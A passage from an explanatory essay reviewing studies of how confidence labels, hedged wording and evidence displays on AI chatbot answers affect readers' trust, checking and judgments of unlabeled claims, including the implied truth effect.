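None of the five indicators significantly changed accuracy ratings compared with a plain answer. This result is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because each confidence format combined high and low versions, whose effects would partly cancel out. It does suggest that adding an indicator doesn't by itself make an answer more believable.

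After collecting the ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was correct. The type of indicator then no longer affected trust in the chatbot, while correctness had a very large effect. On average, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points on a five-point scale) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). The researchers conclude that confidently labeled errors are especially damaging and that developers may be better off labeling cautiously. In ordinary use, however, nobody tells readers the right answer, and a reader who never discovers the error has no reason to lose trust.

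Interviews with eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, suggest why a confidence label can reduce checking. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant took high confidence to mean that the answer had already been checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Someone who reads "85 percent" this way has less reason to check than someone who reads it as a 15 percent chance of error.

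The experiment can't show whether labels change what people do, because participants only judged a single screenshot. They had no decision to make, so they may have paid little attention to the labels. Research on news comes closer to testing this. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 people and found that they relied on warning labels when choosing which news to trust, even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo consider this habit sensible, since the warnings people usually see are written by humans and mostly correct. The same habit would serve readers badly if they relied on an AI's labels before anyone had measured their accuracy.

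### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Labels might work better if they reflected the model's internal probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the information in those probabilities reaches readers. They showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The readers' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Readers of the multiple-choice answers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy, although the models were wrong more often than usual because the researchers had picked questions from across the range of model confidence.

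In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three lengths. Both the wording and the length strongly affected readers' confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses that contained only the answer and the phrase about certainty.

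Each phrase appeared on answers of every quality, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated honest labeling by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The simulation may underestimate the benefit of honest labels, because no participant saw matched wording consistently enough to learn that it was reliable.

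Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence improved participants' estimates, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions. Readers who don't know the subject can learn from a warning that an answer is doubtful, but they also need a way to look up the right one.

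Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, reached a more negative conclusion about matched wording. They measured whether a model's explanation helps a rater judge if its answer is correct:

$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}}+v_{\text{TN}}+v_{\text{FN}}+v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

Each term is the share of raters' judgments that were right when they could see the explanation, for one of four groups of answers. The groups depend on whether the answer was correct and whether raters had judged it correctly without the explanation. Because the groups count equally, a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 even if the model is right 90 percent of the time.

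To test calibrated wording, the researchers ranked a model's responses by its confidence, measured in three ways, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. They varied the share of rewritten responses from none to all. In most settings, the best choice was to hedge every response or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02. If hedging helps raters catch errors, hedging only the doubtful answers should work best.

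This test used three AI models as raters, so it doesn't directly show how people respond to hedges. Zhu and colleagues had compared AI raters with 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics, and the two groups agreed moderately well. But the undergraduates saw ordinary explanations, not calibrated ones. They judged answers correctly 83.6 percent of the time without explanations and 80.9 percent with them. Each figure comes from about 152 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be chance.

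The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' internal probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, and that wording matched to those probabilities gave readers some of that information. Zhu and colleagues think their own confidence measures were too weak to identify which answers needed a hedge. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show small changes in a rater's confidence.

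Explanations helped the AI raters more when they included information from outside the original response. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each factual claim in a smaller model's explanation, then rewrote the explanation with notes beside the doubtful claims. This raised the score by between 0.026 and 0.086 on two sets of factual questions. For mathematics, pointing out where the response disagreed with other attempts at the same problem raised the score by between 0.024 and 0.083.

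Ordinary training can make a model's explanations less helpful for catching its errors. Zhu and colleagues saw this in Tulu 3.1, one of the models they tested, after a stage of training on preferred responses. Among wrong answers in school arithmetic that raters had misjudged without an explanation, raters who saw one caught 72 percent before that stage and 60 percent after it. The researchers suggest that more fluent explanations removed cues that had given the errors away.

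### Showing claims beside their evidence

An interface can also let readers judge the evidence for themselves. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that splits an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. The tool shows which of the answer's claims are supported, which are not, and which of the papers' claims the answer left out.

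Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one and an ordinary interface with source citations for the other. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.68 on a seven-point scale with PaperTrail and 4.22 with citations. But they kept about as much of the drafts' wording in both cases, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, where 1 means no edits. They also found PaperTrail less usable.

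Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behavior, and suggest that people kept relying on the drafts to avoid demanding work. The instructions advised spending about 20 minutes on each task, and participants had to learn a new interface in that time. Reliance was measured by counting changed words rather than corrected errors, so a researcher who checked every claim and found the draft sound would get the same score as one who checked nothing. Lower trust shows that a label worked only if people had trusted the AI more than its accuracy justified.

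People acted on evidence in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 208 people reviewed eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as building it takes. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants chose between using its verdict and doing more research. They had two evidence documents available in the same window, and some also saw a written explanation.

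| What participants saw | How often they used the AI's verdict |
|---|---|
| Certainty above 50% | 62.6% |
| Certainty below 50% | 46.5% |
| Correct verdict | 73.4% |
| Wrong verdict | 35.7% |

The researchers balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common on correct verdicts than on wrong ones. Certainty still changed people's choices by 16 percentage points, which is direct evidence that an uninformative label affects decisions, but correctness changed them by 38 points. In the screenshot experiment, which provided no documents, correctness and confidence had about equal effects. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that readers depend less on a label when they can easily inspect the evidence.

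People seem much more likely to open evidence when it is easy to access. In the fact-checking experiment, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, where the evidence was behind links to outside pages, people clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. The fact-checking task may also have encouraged people to read the documents, since its purpose was to assess claims.

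Written explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Among participants who got a real explanation, 55 to 57 percent opened all the documents, compared with 83 percent of those who didn't get one. The explanations didn't significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, so they didn't cause the overreliance that earlier studies had found. But participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The researchers had also hidden where the documents came from, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of a reputable source, so an invented figure could have reassured them as much as a real one.

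### How readers treat unmarked claims

Labels can also affect how readers judge claims that have no label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), using warnings on false news headlines. Fact-checkers can't review everything, so a headline without a warning may have passed a check or may not have been checked. A reader who thinks it passed will find it more believable than if no headlines had warnings.

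The researchers show that this is a rational response for someone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a simple case where fact-checkers make no mistakes, let π be the share of headlines that are true and *c* the chance that a false one gets a warning. Then

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{no warning})=\frac{\pi}{1-c\,(1-\pi)}$$

If half of all headlines are true and 40 percent of the false ones get warnings, a headline without a warning has a 62.5 percent chance of being true, so readers are right to believe it more than they would at 50 percent. But they will believe it too much if they overestimate how many headlines the fact-checkers have checked.

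In the first of two experiments, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Compared with a control group, these participants rated the marked headlines as somewhat less accurate and the unmarked ones, including the false ones, as somewhat more accurate. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, in which 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When the researchers also tagged some true headlines "TRUE", the effect on unmarked headlines disappeared and reversed slightly. The formula explains why, since the absence of a tag is no evidence either way if true and false headlines are equally likely to get one.

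Later studies of labels for AI-generated content have had mixed results. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that such labels had no significant effect on unlabeled headlines, and that "false" labels didn't significantly change ratings of unlabeled true headlines. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary, unlabeled pictures. The paper suggests an implied truth effect as one explanation, but adds that the labels may have drawn attention away from older kinds of deception. These studies are an imperfect test because a label for AI-generated content marks how an item was made rather than whether it is true.

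None of this research studied assistants that label their own claims. The effect could be stronger there, because readers know that a fact-checking organization can't cover the whole internet, but an assistant that tags a few of its sentences as speculation appears to have considered all of them. The Reality Filter, the set of instructions that people paste into ChatGPT, requires the chatbot to tag every unsupported sentence, so a user who trusts it will take the untagged sentences to be supported.

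Suppose an assistant is right on 78 percent of its claims and tags 40 percent of its wrong claims but none of its right ones. An untagged claim then has an 86 percent chance of being right. A reader who thinks the assistant tags 90 percent of its errors will put that chance at 97 percent. The tags are accurate, since every tagged claim is wrong, but the reader is still overconfident about the untagged claims.

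### Labels as a guide to checking

Defenders of labels can reply that even imperfect labels can help a reader with limited time choose what to check. Suppose a reader has time to check 20 of the sorting model's 100 claims. Choosing at random would find 4.4 errors on average, while checking the 20 tagged "assumed" would find 8. The same strategy would find only 4 of the flat model's errors, slightly fewer than choosing at random. Good labels can therefore help a lot and useless ones do little harm, provided the reader keeps checking as much as before.

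*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this use of labels on a realistic task. The study gave 18 people, mostly students, long AI-written answers that someone else would later rely on. Participants had to make exactly five checks on each answer, for instance by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another model, and then write a note about what remained uncertain. For one answer, they saw sentences labelled low, medium or high for how well supported each seemed. For the other, they used the paper's tool, also called U-Lens, which lists specific doubtful points in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it.

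| Result | Confidence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on claims with no error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgments about checked claims | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 3.9 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in correct judgments. U-Lens therefore helped people decide where to look, but the study doesn't establish that it helped them judge correctly. The study also compared only two kinds of label, so it can't show how either compares with no labels. Participants said that the sentence labels often marked too many sentences and left them to decide which mattered. With U-Lens, they could start from about a dozen points. One participant complained that a low-confidence label on a sentence doesn't show what is in question.

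Participants followed U-Lens's main recommendation for how to check a claim in fewer than half of cases (43 of 90), and 14 of the 18 said they based their final judgment on the evidence they found. Thirteen said U-Lens had pointed out details they would normally have assumed to be right, such as a person's birthplace.

The main drawback was that some participants, by their own account, read the unmarked text less carefully. Another, asked about a factual error in a sentence that U-Lens hadn't marked, said "there is no way I would verify that sentence". This closely resembles the implied truth effect, although the evidence comes from interviews and not from a measured change in belief. The count of wasted checks can't reveal the problem, because someone who uses all five checks on marked errors gets a perfect score however many errors remain in the unmarked text.

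Warren and colleagues cite two studies of other tasks. In one, programmers finished faster when a tool highlighted the parts of AI-written code that they would probably need to edit. In the other, highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones. Highlighting can therefore make readers warier of whatever it marks without helping them tell good claims from bad. In the programming study, the highlights marked something for the reader to do, much as U-Lens does.

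These results favor labels that name the doubtful detail, give a reason and make the relevant passage easy to find. A percentage should come with an explanation of what it measures, since readers understand official probability terms better when the range is printed beside them. An interface also needs to distinguish claims that passed a check from claims nobody checked, because readers tend to assume that unmarked claims passed. Marking every sentence would do this, but it would bring back the clutter that U-Lens was designed to avoid. An interface could instead rank a few claims for checking and display one notice saying how many others are unchecked. Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment suggests that removing the ambiguity would help, but they tagged individual headlines, and readers may overlook one notice at the top of a long answer.
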